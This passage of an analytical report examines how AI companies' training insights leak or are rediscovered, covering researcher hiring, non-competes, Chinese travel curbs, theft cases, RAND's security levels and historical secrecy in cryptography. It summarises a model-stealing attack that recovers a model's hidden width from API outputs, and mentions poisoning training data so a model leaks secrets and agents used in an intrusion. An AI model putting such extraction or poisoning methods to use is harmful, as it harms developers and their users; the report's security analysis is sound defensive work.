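Meta's recruits are a similar case. According to Keenable's *Meta's 2025 raid on OpenAI gave way to a 2026 scramble*, the eight OpenAI researchers who joined in June 2025 included Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren, both of whom OpenAI lists among the 21 foundational contributors to o1. DeepSeek had already published a comparable method, so Meta would have gained mainly from their practical experience and any later improvements OpenAI had kept private. Outsiders can't tell how much it gained. Some companies have sued over departing staff,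 but an accusation doesn't prove that a method moved either.

Economists can measure such transfers better in industries that patent their inventions. Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, studied inventors who changed employer. They matched each patent an inventor had obtained before moving with a similar patent by someone who had not joined the new company, then compared how often the new company cited each one before and after the move. If citations of the recruit's patents rose more than citations of the matched patents, they attributed the difference to the move. This method, called difference-in-differences, accounts for general growth in the company's interest in the subject.

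Singh and Agrawal estimated that hiring an inventor increased the company's use of that inventor's earlier work by about 202% on average, or 219% in the version published in 2011. At 202%, a company that would otherwise have cited the inventor's earlier patents 10 times would cite them about 30 times. Recruits building on their own earlier ideas accounted for almost half of the increase, so their new colleagues learned less than the total suggests. The recruits' share fell surprisingly slowly over time.

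Patents are public, so the new company could have used the inventions without hiring anyone. The result suggests that hiring inventors helps a company use even published ideas, which fits the trouble skilled teams have had reproducing AI methods from papers. It is weaker evidence about secret methods. Some companies may also have hired an inventor because they had already decided to work on the same problem, which would exaggerate the effect of the move.

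### Non-competes, paid leave and travel limits

A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a rival for some time after leaving. California law voids these clauses for almost all employees, so a researcher can leave OpenAI on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday. Trade-secret law still forbids the researcher to take documents or reveal confidential methods, but a former employer is unlikely to find out what the researcher says in meetings at the new company. Many trading firms are in New York, Chicago or London, where they can make departing staff wait before joining a rival, so they may be a misleading model for AI companies in California.

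*Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* used changes in American state laws to measure the effects of these agreements. When a state made them easier to enforce, companies invested more in research but obtained fewer patents. Inventors also changed jobs less, and there were signs that knowledge spread more slowly. California's ban on noncompetes therefore probably speeds the spread of AI methods, though the paper did not study AI companies separately.

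Ward Hadaway's *Restrictive covenants and reform* explains that British employers can enforce a non-compete only if it is reasonable in scope and length and protects a legitimate business interest. Former DeepMind employees told Business Insider that staff on projects such as Gemini often faced six-month restrictions, and senior researchers up to a year. TechSpot's *Google's DeepMind accused of paying AI staff to do nothing* reports that some spent the time on "garden leave", with full pay but no right to work elsewhere. Google replied that it used non-competes "selectively".

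If inside information is typically useful for only a few months, six months of leave would make much of a researcher's knowledge out of date. It would not have been long enough to protect OpenAI's reasoning method, and researchers keep their practical skills during it. The leave may also become shorter. The British government published options for reform in November 2025, and according to Mondaq, one was to cap non-competes at three months.

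China restricts foreign travel by some AI staff. The controls began at DeepSeek in early 2026, and other companies later asked top researchers to hand over their passports, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. By May, leading AI staff at private companies including Alibaba needed official approval to go abroad, according to anonymous sources in Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). In September the authorities extended the requirement to some executives' spouses and children, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in 黃 (2026), *怕都跑去美國？* ("Afraid they'll all run off to America?"). The requirement is not a blanket ban, and it is unclear how many families it covers.

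Under formal rules that took effect on 15 September, China can stop citizens from leaving if they violate technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

These limits make it harder for American companies to recruit experienced Chinese researchers, but do not stop researchers from moving between companies inside China. The limits also protect only what Chinese developers have not published, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have published many of their methods. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) ("Fearing technology leaks, China restricts specialists from leaving") relays Bloomberg's suggestion that the policy could lead ambitious researchers to emigrate early in their careers. They would leave knowing little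 that China wants to protect, but China would lose whatever they went on to discover.

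## Leaks, theft and attempts to prevent them

Since 2023, several cases have become public in which an AI company's confidential material leaked or someone allegedly tried to take it. None is known to have given a leading rival a new training method.

| Case | What escaped | Known gain to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | Outsiders could run the model; no known gain to a leading company |
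| Linwei Ding, 2022–23 | Chip and data-centre designs | None known |
| xAI's lawsuits, from 2025 | Allegedly, trade secrets | Alleged |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Product code | Unknown |
| Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic, 2026 | Business records | None known |
| Arrest of an OpenAI engineer, 2026 | Unknown; allegedly an attempt to record meetings | None known |

### Weights, product code and business records

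Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to approved researchers in February 2023. Within about a week someone had posted the weights for anyone to download, and hobbyists were soon running the smallest version on laptops. The leak gave a capable model to people who could not have trained one. It did not spread a new method, and leading companies probably gained little from it, because Meta had already described the design and training in a paper.

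In 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent. The code gives the model tools and instructions, but does not include the model's weights or the methods used to train it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count such "scaffolding" as an algorithmic insight, so rivals may have learned something useful about how to run an agent. It is hard to tell whether any of them improved a product as a result.

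In October 2026 eSecurity Planet reported that researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, had used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. Cathedral said the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said the intrusion did not expose model weights, source code or conversations, and that Cathedral had overstated the risk.

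The same month, according to TechSpot, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, but a recorder in a meeting room would pick up plans and methods.

### Linwei Ding and Google's chip designs

The case of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, has the most detailed public record. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips, a network card for fast communication between machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. A rival could have used them to build better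 facilities for training models, but they did not contain training methods.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The government's expert witnesses said the documents would let him "skip huge parts of the design process", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). His lawyer replied that he had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them. There is no public evidence that Zhisuan or anyone else built anything from them.

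In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charges required proof that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of such evidence but let the theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing.

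Prosecution was slow compared with the spread of AI methods. Ding copied files for almost a year, and prosecutors indicted him in March 2024, 22 months after he started. If he had taken a new training method and immediately passed it to a capable rival, the rival would have had ample time to use it before anyone was charged.

### What trade-secret law covers

Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets because more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of them. The jury disagreed, but a company does lose protection if it fails to take reasonable measures to keep information secret. It must also show that the other party obtained the information by improper means, which do not include reverse-engineering a product or piecing together public information, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026). A rival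 that discovers the same method independently does not violate trade secret law either.

AI may weaken this protection further. Courts do not protect information that others can readily work out, and lawyers expect courts to decide soon how AI changes that standard. One lawyer suggested that a secret would be hard to defend if someone "coding in his basement using Claude" could find it, but that the case would be different if finding it took a team of scientists with a specially adapted model.

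Companies still sue over trade secrets, which lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute to fierce competition for engineers and the lack of other legal protection for AI technology. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken confidential material before accepting a job at OpenAI. It then sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to obtain trade secrets, which OpenAI denied. Even if an employee copied files, xAI would have to connect the copying to OpenAI. It would be harder still for outsiders to find out whether OpenAI's models improved because of it.

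### Why successful thefts are missing from the record

The known cases are a biased sample. They became public because someone posted the material openly, announced the intrusion or got caught. A thief who copies a document leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice, and someone who overhears a method leaves even less trace. A company that discovers a theft may not want to tell its customers and investors. The record therefore overrepresents clumsy thieves, and the lack of known gains to rivals is weak evidence that theft doesn't help them.

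However, accusers can exaggerate their losses. A company that sues a competitor has a commercial reason to do so, and governments competing over AI have political reasons.

Release dates provide a rough check on whether rivals stole the method behind OpenAI's o1. No rival released a reasoning model before OpenAI announced o1, so it is unlikely that a capable rival stole the method early and used it well. But someone could have stolen it later, or a rival could have had it without realising how useful it was.

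### Inferring a model's design from its public interface

Outsiders can also learn about a model without entering the company's systems. They can study its answers, measure how quickly it responds or train another model on its output (distillation).

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., March 2024) showed that an ordinary customer could work out the width of some of OpenAI's models, which was hidden from users. In its last step, a language model turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token it could write next. The length of this list is the model's width, perhaps a few thousand, while there may be 100,000 possible tokens. If the width were two, every set of scores would be a blend of the same two patterns, however many tokens there were. In general, the number of independent patterns in the scores equals the width, so someone who collects enough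 sets of scores can find the width by counting the patterns.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that recovered the whole last layer of two small, older OpenAI models for under $20, apart from some ambiguity in how the layer's numbers are arranged. The attack also revealed the undisclosed width of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers told the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder and more expensive. OpenAI, for example, restricted the combination of two features that the attack relied on.

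A layer's width helps outsiders estimate a model's size but reveals little about how the developer trained it. In an earlier RAND study, experts disagreed widely about how much more an attacker could recover this way. Providers can close such gaps by returning less information, though they cannot hide what users can see the product do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend this restriction even at a fairly low level of security.

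### Why the most valuable insights can be hard to protect

For the most thorough public study of how insights escape, which RAND published in July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten of them at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They compiled 44 ways to obtain an insight, including stolen passwords, bribery, planted job candidates and armed break-ins. Most of these came from RAND's earlier work on model weights. The team added six:

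- getting information from former employees;
- drawing secrets out of staff in seemingly innocent conversation;
- watching or listening from outside a building;
- hiding cameras or microphones inside it;
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder;
- tampering with training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

Insights can leak more easily than weights because a small amount of information can be enough to convey them. DeepSeek-R1's weights fill about 670 gigabytes at one byte each, so a company has some chance of noticing an unusual transfer. But someone could explain DeepSeek's method of balancing the load between experts in two sentences.

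Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect:

- **Size.** One person can memorise a few lines of pseudocode, but not a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code.
- **Access.** The more employees need an insight for their work, the more people can leak it.
- **Medium.** A training recipe may exist as code, in a document and in people's memories at the same time, and each needs different protection.
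- **Observability.** Outsiders can infer some insights from a product's behaviour, as with the first reasoning models.

Researchers found no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, so a company can't assume that its most valuable methods will be too complicated to steal. Even the idea behind the transformer could have leaked through an overheard phone call. The listener would still have had to make the idea work, as ByteDance found when it tried to reproduce R1 from a published paper.

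The experts worried most about people, especially employees who reveal too much in conversations or conference talks. They also thought even an amateur with a budget of $1,000 could sometimes steal secrets, for example by using exposed passwords or badly configured systems. A newer risk is that an AI coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may suggest secret code to an employee who isn't allowed to see it.

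These are the experts' judgements, not measurements of how often each attack succeeds. The experts gave yes-or-no ratings, which the team converted to a five-point scale. Most of them were security specialists, and RAND lists only one under AI research, so the panel was better placed to assess threats than to judge how much secrecy would slow research.

### Five levels of security and what they cost

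Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the one before. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Examples of added measures | Cost in openness and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with several days and $1,000 | Intrusion detection, private test versions of models | Minimal |
| 2 | A professional hacker with several weeks and $10,000 | Sharing research only with teams that need it, encrypted devices, exit procedures for leavers | Small, with less sharing between teams |
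| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments with codewords, no personal devices, monitoring of staff behaviour | Noticeable limits on collaboration and flexibility |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, $10 million and state resources | Two-person access, shielded rooms, travel approval, review of publications | Changes how the whole organisation works |
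| 5 | 1,000 specialists with several years, $1 billion and state resources | Isolated buildings, government-style vetting, no remote work, possibly housing on site | Severe, with no exceptions for urgent work |

The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets so that few people know all of them. In an invented example, a company has a secret recipe for training models with less compute. Dr Chen, who works on data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the training text.

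With no compartments, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. At level 2, Chen asks her manager, who gets her a summary from the other team. At level 3, the summary contains none of the recipe's techniques and passes through a monitored channel. The transfer raises an alert because the two teams have never exchanged material. At level 4, two people must approve the transfer, and the document carries a hidden marker that would identify its recipient if it leaked. At level 5, Chen does not know who works on the recipe. She applies through an administrative office, a security officer reviews the summary, and two people carry it over on a storage device.

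Someone who hacked Chen's account would get the whole recipe in the first case but only a summary at level 2 or above. However, asking a question now requires a formal procedure instead of a single message. This is a serious drawback in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas. Vetting also shrinks the pool of researchers, because level 5 may restrict some insights to people cleared by a single country.

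The experts largely agreed on the first two levels and disagreed about the higher ones. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered shielded rooms and similar measures essential against foreign states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these measures were worth the money. Hardly anyone disputed that strong security would be expensive, but the experts disagreed about whether the secrets justified the expense.

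Some insights give an advantage for only weeks, but the isolated buildings and vetting systems of level 5 can take years to set up, possibly with government help. A company that starts setting them up only after a major discovery will be too late to protect it this way.

Even level 5 does not guarantee protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define it as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Insiders can still reveal whatever is in their own compartments. That does limited damage if a breakthrough consists of many separate techniques, but if it is one compact idea, a single compartment may contain all of it.

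### Sanctions and export controls

Governments have also tried to keep techniques from spreading. On 19 October 2026 the United States sanctioned Ding's company Zhisuan, the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related investment entities, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The US government accuses them of taking part in or supporting significant theft of trade secrets. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. Such penalties may deter investors from backing people who steal trade secrets, but they cannot reverse a leak that has already happened.

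On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported. Under the draft, a Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. According to ChinaTalk, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

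The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, so other developers could keep using GRPO, latent attention and the other methods DeepSeek has published. The controls would matter more for future methods, particularly if they led Chinese developers to publish less or later. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, so the controls might have little effect on them.

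Officials can check a contract or a delivery of code much more easily than a conversation. That may be one reason China also restricts foreign travel by some of its AI researchers.

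## Secrecy and rediscovery in earlier industries and sciences

Modern machine learning is so young that few of its secrets have a full public history. More such histories exist for older industries and sciences, including some for methods that governments hid for decades. These records help to estimate how soon rivals learn what a company is doing and how often someone else makes the same discovery independently.

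### How soon industrial secrets leaked

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield reported data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals learned within 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop a product or process, and within about a year they knew in detail how a new one worked. Processes tended to leak more slowly than products, probably because a rival can buy a product and take it apart but can't inspect another company's factory.

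These figures are disclosure delays, so they leave out the time rivals then needed to build something similar. The true delays may have been shorter, since firms can't report leaks they never noticed. Rivals would typically have heard of a three-year project by its halfway point.

Companies took longer to use new knowledge than to hear about it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measured how long American companies took to cite each other's work. The most common lag was 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for technology. Language model developers are much faster, at least with published methods. Moonshot used several of DeepSeek's techniques within 6 to 13 months.

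Companies can also patent an invention, but they must then publish how it works. In surveys from the 1980s and 1990s, research executives in American manufacturing generally rated secrecy and a head start above patents for protecting processes. Rivals can often work around a patent, and it is hard to prove that a competitor is using a patented process inside its plant. Methods for training AI models are similarly hard for outsiders to observe, because customers use the finished model without seeing how the company made it.

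### Multiple discovery in science

Secrecy does not prevent independent rediscovery. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in the early 1960s that several people normally make the same scientific discovery independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. He thought many discoveries that seem to have been made only once would have been made again if the first announcement had not stopped other researchers from finishing their work.

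Merton's argument is plausible but hard to turn into a rate of rediscovery, because a list of multiple discoveries leaves out everything that only one person found. Software flaws allow better measurements, since developers keep dated records of who reported each one.

### How often people find the same software flaw

Intelligence agencies sometimes keep a software flaw secret so that they can use it to break into computers. They therefore want to know how soon someone else will find it. In 2017 RAND checked how many of the 207 flaws that a private research group had collected over 14 years had become public. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 reports of flaws, nearly all serious, in four programs and found that a second party had reported the same flaw 12.7% of the time overall.

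To compare results from different periods, suppose that a flaw has the same chance of rediscovery every year. If others find a fraction p of the flaws in t years, the yearly rate is:

1 − (1 − p)^(1/t)

| Flaws | Found by others | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's private collection | 0.87% in 90 days | 3.5% |
| RAND's private collection | 5.7% in one year | 5.7% |
| RAND's private collection | 40% in up to 14 years | 3.6% |
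| Chrome (Google's browser) | 10.2% in one year | 10.2% |
| Firefox (Mozilla's browser) | 14.0% before the flaw became public | About 14% |
| Android (Google's phone software) | 21.9% in one year | 21.9% |

The RAND percentages come from CyberScoop. The third yearly rate is too low, because the group found its flaws at different times and most had been in the collection for less than 14 years. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, RAND also estimated that a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. If the risk were constant, that would imply a yearly rate of 13–14%, so RAND's results imply different rates. The risk probably varies from flaw to flaw, and a flaw can also become public without anyone rediscovering it.

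The two studies' results differ partly because they covered different types of flaw. RAND's collection resembled what a government might use for spying, while Herr and colleagues' data came from ordinary bug reports, often by people using the same testing tools. Flaws that are easier to find get more duplicate reports. The bug-reporting company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that it received duplicate reports for 16.9% of its most serious flaws and 28.1% of those one level below.

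The studies also counted different events. RAND counted a rediscovery only when the flaw became public, so it missed anyone who found the flaw and kept quiet. RAND's Ablon acknowledged in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* that comparing several private collections would have been better. Herr and colleagues could count second reports only until the flaw became public, usually when the developer released a fix. In Chrome, 6.9% of flaws had a second report within a month. At that pace, 58% would have had one within a year, but 10.2% did. Fixes had ended the count for many flaws, and people may already have found the easy ones.

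Both studies therefore probably understate how often people find the same flaw. At 5.7% a year, a flaw has an even chance of staying secret for about 12 years, compared with less than three years at 21.9%.

AI appears to be raising these rates. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing program Samba, wrote on a security mailing list in May that people were reporting "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs more than once. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now tells anyone who uses AI to find a flaw to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such flaws at once, often on the same day. According to Tom's Hardware, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, wrote that flaws found with AI are "pretty much by definition not secret".

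These are maintainers' impressions, and Samba's rate covers minor flaws that Herr and colleagues left out. But people who give similar models the same code would plausibly get similar answers. AI companies that use similar models for research might also find the same training methods at about the same time. Confirming a new training method would take longer than confirming a flaw, because it may need a large experiment, while a program can often test a suspected flaw in seconds.

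### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Public-key cryptography lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, got the idea in 1969 from a 1940s Bell Labs paper, according to Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*. In the Bell Labs scheme, the person receiving a phone call adds noise to the line and subtracts it afterwards, so an eavesdropper hears only noise and the caller doesn't need a key.

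In January 1970 Ellis showed in a classified paper that a digital version was possible in principle. According to Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Ellis's scheme relied on large tables and was "thoroughly impractical". Clifford Cocks found a workable method in November 1973, described in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973). The receiver picks two prime numbers and sends only their product, N, to the sender.

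Suppose the primes are 5 and 7, so N is 35. To send the number 2, the sender raises it to the power of 35, divides by 35 and transmits the remainder, 18. The receiver uses the primes to work out the exponent that reverses this, which is 11. Raising 18 to the power of 11 and dividing by 35 leaves a remainder of 2. An eavesdropper would have to factor N to find that exponent. That is easy for 35, but nobody knew a practical way to do it for very large numbers.

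In 1974 another GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, found a method similar to one that the American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method. GCHQ did not publicly disclose its work until 1997, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. The dates rely on GCHQ's own documents, but Schneier reports that experts consider them valid.

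The British agency GCHQ kept its discovery of public-key cryptography secret for more than two decades, but its lead over academics was much shorter. They reached Ellis's idea about six years after he did, Cocks's after about four years and Williamson's after about two.

### Differential cryptanalysis at IBM

In the early 1970s a team at IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 for unclassified data. By 1974 the team knew of a powerful attack on such ciphers. The team called it the "T attack", and outsiders later named it differential cryptanalysis.

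In each of its 16 rounds, DES combines part of the message with part of the key, giving 0 where two bits match and 1 where they differ. Suppose an attacker has two pieces of text, 1010 and 0110, which differ in their first two bits. If the key is 0011, the texts become 1001 and 0101, which still differ in the same two bits. The key changes both texts but not the difference between them, so an attacker can follow the difference without knowing the key.

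The cipher then scrambles the result with lookup tables, but not perfectly. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) gives an example in which 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs with a certain difference produce the same output difference, whereas an even spread would give two. The attacker encrypts many chosen pairs and looks for results that fit the most likely pattern of differences, which reveals part of the key.

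IBM's team defended DES by limiting any output difference to 8 of the 32 pairs, or a quarter, and by arranging the cipher so that a pattern had to pass through many tables. If the tables are treated as independent, a pattern that passes through ten of them has a probability of at most (1/4)¹⁰, about one in a million. Outsiders later published a differential attack that needed about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ chosen messages, far too many to be practical.

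The government published the whole DES algorithm but not the reasons for its design. IBM had designed DES to resist differential cryptanalysis, an attack that was not yet publicly known. After talking to the US National Security Agency (NSA), IBM agreed to keep its reasons secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries. Many outsiders suspected that the secrecy hid a deliberate weakness.

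In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the ideas behind differential cryptanalysis to break FEAL, a cipher proposed by the Japanese company NTT, and Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began to study the method. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and papers by Biham and Shamir soon followed. Biham and Shamir write in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that Coppersmith revealed IBM's earlier knowledge only after 18 years.

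### Why one secret outlasted the other

| Method | Found in secret | Found or published openly | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
| RSA | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Murphy, then Biham and Shamir, 1990 | 16 years |

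In both cases, few people knew the secret, and those who did took it seriously. GCHQ's mathematicians worked under official secrecy laws, and outsiders could not examine a product that used their idea. Their methods were also inefficient. Williamson's *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* notes that one of his schemes transmits three bits for each bit of the message, compared with two for Cocks's.

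IBM kept its secret even though companies were using DES and anyone could read the algorithm. Researchers worked out several of the design rules from the published tables, but this did not quickly lead them to the attack. Few outsiders had the skill to look for it. According to Schneier's *The Legacy of DES*, nobody outside the NSA had the expertise to analyse DES when IBM submitted it. The shortage was already visible in 1973, when the US government first asked the public for a cipher and received none that met its criteria, according to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*.

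Demand may explain why public-key cryptography was rediscovered so much sooner than differential cryptanalysis. Anyone who wanted to communicate securely over a computer network had to find a way to share keys, so the problem attracted outsiders. Differential cryptanalysis was useful mainly for breaking ciphers, and few academics worked on that before the late 1980s. Both secret leads ended when independent researchers rediscovered the techniques, and neither secret is known to have leaked before then.

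These two cases can't show how long secrets typically last. People remember them because the secrecy lasted unusually long and the owners eventually revealed what they had. Governments may have older secrets that nobody has rediscovered, and historians give little attention to methods that outsiders rediscovered within weeks.

### The laser that nobody could build from a paper

A rival may know that a method exists and still be unable to use it. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one in early 1968 and had a more sophisticated version by that autumn. The work stayed classified for two years, and the laboratory announced it in early 1970.

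In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building the laser, and he later interviewed their North American sources. None of the scientists he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. They succeeded through visits, phone calls or hiring. Four of the 12 links through which the know-how spread involved someone moving to another laboratory for a long period.

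Some authors left out details on purpose. One Canadian scientist told Collins that a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". But often the experts did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and implied that the shape had to be very precise. One British group found such electrodes impossible to make. Another British group filed them roughly to shape, and an American group used aluminium banister rail. Both methods were completely successful. Collins estimates that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. Another group built what it thought was an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work and gave up.

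The Canadian lead was also probably shorter than the classified period. Collins mentions in a footnote that a British government laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind in building the more sophisticated version. If the Canadians had built it by autumn 1968, both rivals probably had it before the announcement. Neither seems to have thought of the simpler first version, so they apparently developed the second independently.

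Software is easier to pass on, because a copied program is identical to the original and usually runs the same way on similar machines. AI developers have also reproduced systems from written descriptions alone, as with AlphaFold 3. If a description leaves out a setting, a team can automatically try many values for it, which is much harder with electrodes.

Some of the difficulty remains when developers publish a method without the full program. ByteDance, for example, could not match DeepSeek's reinforcement learning results by following the paper alone. A large training run resembles building a laser more than running a short program does, because engineers have to recognise faults in thousands of chips working together. Collins's finding therefore applies most to methods that work only at large scale, and least to short algorithms that run on an ordinary computer.

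### What carries over to machine learning

Outsiders don't see training methods in use, which was also the main advantage Mansfield's firms had in keeping their processes secret. An AI company that lets customers use a model only through its own servers reveals even less than the US government did when it published the DES encryption algorithm. Outsiders studied DES for years without discovering the attack it was designed to resist.

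Cryptography in the 1970s had few skilled outsiders, while machine learning has many thousands of researchers, and several companies spend billions of dollars on the same problems. GCHQ's lead of two to six years is therefore a more relevant comparison than IBM's sixteen, though even that is probably too long a forecast for an ordinary improvement. At least one other company seems to have found the Chinchilla result before DeepMind published it.

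AI companies would also find it hard to impose the secrecy a state can. GCHQ's staff could not take their knowledge to a commercial rival, whereas AI researchers in California can change employers freely. A company could restrict a secret to a few insiders, as GCHQ did, more easily than it could reproduce the legal penalties for disclosure.

Rediscovery rates for software flaws do not transfer directly to learning algorithms. Everyone who searches Chrome for flaws examines the same code, which usually contains some. Researchers looking for a better learning algorithm do not know whether one exists or what it would look like. Software flaws may still be the better comparison once AI systems do much of the searching, because the many duplicate reports at Linux came from people using similar tools on a shared problem.

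Rivals can also learn more from a success in machine learning than they could in cryptography. Outsiders could not tell from DES that a new kind of attack existed, and GCHQ sold nothing that would have hinted at public-key methods. When a developer releases a much more capable or cheaper AI model, as happened with o1 in 2024, rivals can infer that it has probably found a new method. To avoid this, a developer would have to hide its results as well as its method, and forgo the income from selling the model.

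## How long an efficient general learning algorithm could be kept secret

Nobody has an efficient general learning algorithm, a method that would learn any human skill from about as much experience and computation as a person uses. How long its discoverer could keep it secret depends especially on how much there is to explain, how many people it takes to develop and how much computing power it needs. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has published guesses about all three.

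### Byrnes's case for a compact algorithm

In June 2025, Byrnes argued that language models will never run a large, ambitious project without human help, however much developers scale them up. He expects that a different kind of learning algorithm will do that, and that it will produce superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) soon afterwards.

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes regards the whole cortex as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random. People use it for vision, language and movement, and also for farming, science and rocketry, which evolution can't have prepared it for. So at least one algorithm of this kind exists, but nobody knows how it works. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the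 layers do, and the simulations based on them are still toy models.

The design must also be fairly small, because it has to fit in about 25,000 genes that specify the rest of the body too. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes at two bits each. That is far smaller than the weights of a leading language model, so most of what an adult knows must come from learning. Still, 750 megabytes could hold a very long list of design details. The size of the genome therefore implies that the algorithm is much smaller than a trained model, but not that someone could explain it in a short conversation.

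Byrnes thinks the discovery will probably come in 5 to 25 years, and that progress towards it depends on researchers who experiment with toy models and post their papers and code publicly. He sees almost no chance that governments will restrict this work. He points out that the United States once put export controls on an algorithm, but it spread anyway and the courts struck the controls down.

Once the new method does something impressive that language models can't, Byrnes guesses that reaching superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research, which ten people could do in three years or less.

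### What it would cost to run and train

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run an AI that thinks at human speed and does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann.

The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each carries 0.1 to 1 signals a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴. Byrnes counts one arithmetic operation per signal, which puts the brain at about 10¹⁴ operations a second at most, compared with 8.3 × 10¹³ for the graphics card.

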